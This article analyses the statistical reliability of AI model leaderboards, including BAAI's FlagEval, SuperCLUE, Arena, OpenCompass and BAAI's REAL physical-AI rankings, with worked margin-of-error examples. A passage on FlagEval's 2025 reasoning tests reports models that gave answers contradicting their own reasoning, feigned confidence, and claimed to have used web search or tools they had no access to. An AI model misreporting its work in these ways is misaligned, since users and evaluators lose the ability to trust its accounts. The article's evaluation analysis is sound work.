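If a second, equally good model answers a separate set of 500 questions, its score has the same standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points. The gap will be less than about twice that, or 5 points, 95% of the time. So a score of 83% against 80% would be weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

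Evaluators usually give every model the same questions, which narrows the margin of error on the gap between two models' scores. A question that both models miss lowers both scores equally, so the gap depends only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If there are d of these among n questions, the standard error of a small gap is roughly √d / n.

If one model gets 410 of the 500 questions right and the other gets 400, the gap is 2 points. If only the first model is right on 15 questions and only the second on 5, d is 20 and the standard error is 0.9 points, so the gap is slightly larger than chance would easily explain. If the split is 30 to 20, d is 50 and the standard error rises to 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain the same 2-point gap.

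BAAI would have needed about 170,000 questions to rule out luck as the explanation for GPT-4's 0.15-point lead over Doubao-Pro, even if the two models had differed on only 10% of the questions.

Luck also helps explain why Meta's 27 variants matter. If 27 equally good variants each took a 500-question test, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high on average, even with no cheating in the answers.

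SuperCLUE treats models that score within one point of each other as tied. In November 2026, 快科技 reported that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max (61.61), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (61.46) and Tencent's Hy4 (61.01) shared first place in China. This is more sensible than ranking them separately, but one point may still be too small a margin.

Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69 on SuperCLUE's agentic programming test, and the earlier versions had run out of time on 69.23% and 26.92% of it. These figures are all multiples of 1/26, so the test probably has 26 tasks, each worth almost 4 points. If programming were one of six equally weighted parts, solving one more task would add 0.64 points to a model's total, which is more than the gap between Qwen4-Max and Hy4.

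A fixed margin also doesn't adjust for the number of questions. Arena (formerly LMArena) calculates a margin for each model from its votes, and IT之家 treats gaps within that margin as ties. In its list for late November 2026, the models in 17th and 30th place were 8 points apart, so the 13-place difference meant very little.

### Other rankings of the same models

BAAI's 2025 vision-language leaderboard ranks models separately in Chinese and English, which is the best safeguard against being misled by an overall figure that mixes the two. Someone who works mostly in Chinese can use the Chinese rank and ignore the overall figure.

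The mix also makes it harder to compare FlagEval with other evaluators. OpenCompass gives eight scores each to most of the leading language models of late 2024. These apparently come from well-known public tests of reasoning, science, mathematics and coding, nearly all in English. The table compares the simple average of each model's eight scores with its rank in BAAI's arena in March 2025. The arena may have used slightly different versions of the models.

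| Model | Average on OpenCompass | Place on BAAI's arena |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 77.7 | Tied for first |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 69.8 | Not in the top ten |
| Doubao-pro (December) | 68.0 | Tied for first |
| GPT-4o (August) | 67.1 | Ninth |
| GLM-4-Plus | 60.7 | Tied for first |

Both evaluations rated o1-mini very highly, but their results for GLM-4-Plus were completely different. It tied with o1-mini on the arena but seems to have solved only one of the 30 competition problems in OpenCompass's hardest mathematics test, while o1-mini solved 17. Hardly anyone on the arena asked about mathematics, so being bad at it did little harm to GLM-4-Plus's score there. Claude, by contrast, had good exam results but little success among Chinese voters.

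OpenCompass's results are closer to BAAI's fixed-answer results from June 2024. Moonshot-v1 ranked fifth in those results, and the version on OpenCompass scores lower than the August version of Doubao-pro on all eight tests. FlagEval had also ranked Doubao-pro first for mathematics. On OpenCompass, the August Doubao-pro beats the August GPT-4o on only two tests, which appear to be the two mathematics tests.

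By the end of 2024, whether Doubao outscored GPT-4o depended on the version of GPT-4o. The December Doubao-pro beat OpenAI's November version on six of the eight tests but the August version on only three, because OpenAI's update had lowered GPT-4o's score on five tests. A December ranking could therefore have put either company ahead without any mistake by the evaluator.

For image generation, the best outside check is *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released*, from the University of Hong Kong. Jiang, Wu and colleagues asked people with art training to choose between two pictures at a time, and turned the choices into Elo ratings. ByteDance's Dreamina came first with 1123, followed by Baidu's ERNIE Bot with 1105 and Midjourney v6.1 with 1094. FLUX.1 Pro came sixth of 22. BAAI's later image table put FLUX.1 schnell, a faster and less capable version, fifth of nine, which is at least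 compatible with the Hong Kong result.

The two teams judged pictures on similar qualities but collected raters' opinions differently. BAAI's raters score each picture, whereas Jiang and colleagues argue that choosing between two pictures is easier and more consistent. But they also used three raters and a numerical scale when they tested how well models edit existing pictures, because raters had to consider the original too. Doubao came first in that test and fourth in the other.

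How an evaluator treats safety affects the rankings more. BAAI gives safety a small weight in its overall image score, while Jiang and colleagues ranked it separately. They asked models for harmful pictures and gave the highest marks to those that refused and explained why. Dreamina ranked first for quality but 18th for safety, and Midjourney ranked third for quality but 20th for safety. GPT-4o was seventh for quality and first for safety, so an evaluator could move it above Dreamina by giving safety more weight.

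A company's name isn't much of a guide to the quality of its models. Baidu's ERNIE Bot came second, but its other image generator, Wenxin Yige 2, came 19th.

### New questions for reasoning models

BAAI made its most careful attempt to avoid contamination in September 2025. Its FlagEval team tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and published the results in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and several from DeepSeek.

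The team wrote new problems or found ones that appeared online after most of the models were trained. For college subjects, it searched for course materials with phrases such as "Spring 2025" and "solutions". It chose questions with short answers that a program could check, and rewrote some so that a guess would be right less than half the time. It then dropped questions that almost every model it tried could answer, and staff who knew the subject checked the official solutions. That left 41 questions.

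With only 41 questions, each is worth 2.4 points. A model that gets 60% right has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so this part of the test can identify only large differences between models. The report also covers word puzzles, code-breaking, following instructions and responses to harmful requests. Its authors warn that many of their error bars are wide.

The team ran each problem four times to account for variation between runs. According to the project's web page, FlagEval's *A Preliminary Contamination-Free Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, the error bars on the main charts show the standard deviation. If that is the spread across the four runs, it leaves out the variation due to which questions the team happened to find, and the true uncertainty is larger.

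GPT-5 models did best on text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead on ROME, BAAI's new visual test. Reasoning before answering clearly helped models with difficult text problems but made little difference on visual ones.

The more worrying results concerned the models' reasoning. Models sometimes reached one conclusion in their reasoning and gave another as their answer. Some were clearly unsure while reasoning but answered with complete confidence, and many of the best models claimed to have searched the web or used a tool they had no access to. An AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, did most of the checking for these problems, but the team looked at samples and found few obvious errors.

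BAAI graded only the final answer, so its accuracy scores don't distinguish a lucky guess from a sound solution.

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, the team found that it could solve most of the text problems. Some had been online for months, so the model may have been trained on them, but it did just as well on a newer set of prompts. The team decided to stop updating the text part of the test and said it was "very pessimistic about the remaining value of problem-based evaluation" at a reasonable cost.

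### BAAI as a competitor

BAAI builds its own models, so it has a reason to design tests that suit them. There is no sign that it used FlagEval to put them first in 2024, as none was in the top five in June or among the 13 models in the debate trials. But an evaluator can also favour its own models indirectly, by choosing which abilities to test.

This matters more now that BAAI launches tests and models together. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, BAAI launched REAL, an evaluation system for physical AI (models that predict or act in the physical world), at the same event as two of its own models, Innata-0 and Physis-V1-Preview. BAAI said Innata-0 came first on 9 of 18 tests of physical understanding. Its president, Wang Zhongyuan, called REAL objective and fair.

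REAL opened with four rankings:

| Ranking | Models | Test | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | 16 | 1,113 questions | Kling 4.0, 53.32 |
| Reasoning about the physical world | 30 | 13,262 questions | Gemini 4 Argon, 75 |
| Robot control in simulation | 10 | 98 tasks | Pi0.5, 59.83 |
| Control of real robots | 10 | 50 tasks | InternVLA-A1.5, 66.56 |

None of the four leaders is a BAAI model. If BAAI entered its own models, they didn't win.

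World models predict how a scene will change, and the ones in this ranking do it by generating video. Closed models averaged 48.7 and open-weight ones 30.3. The choice of questions is far too small a factor to explain that gap, but the choice of models may have affected it. MiniMax's H3, the best open-weight model, came eighth. It had been fourth in Artificial Analysis's October ranking of video with audio. The two rankings cover different models, but H3 may also be better at making attractive clips than at getting the physics right. BAAI found that physics was a common weakness.

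The reasoning test has more than 300 times as many questions as the 2025 set of 41 college questions, but it is more vulnerable to contamination because BAAI took its questions from 27 public benchmarks. General-purpose closed models took the top three places, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, in fifth with 65.8. The average score was 83.8 for understanding science but 37.8 for short-term memory.

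Cheating is much harder in tests on real robots, because a model has to do the task in front of the evaluators. These tests are also slow. BAAI ran 5,000 trials, or 500 for each model, with 10 on each task. If the scores are success rates, InternVLA-A1.5's 66.56 has a standard error of at least 2 points. Results on a single task are less certain, since a model that succeeds on 7 of 10 tries could easily get 5 or 9 the next time.
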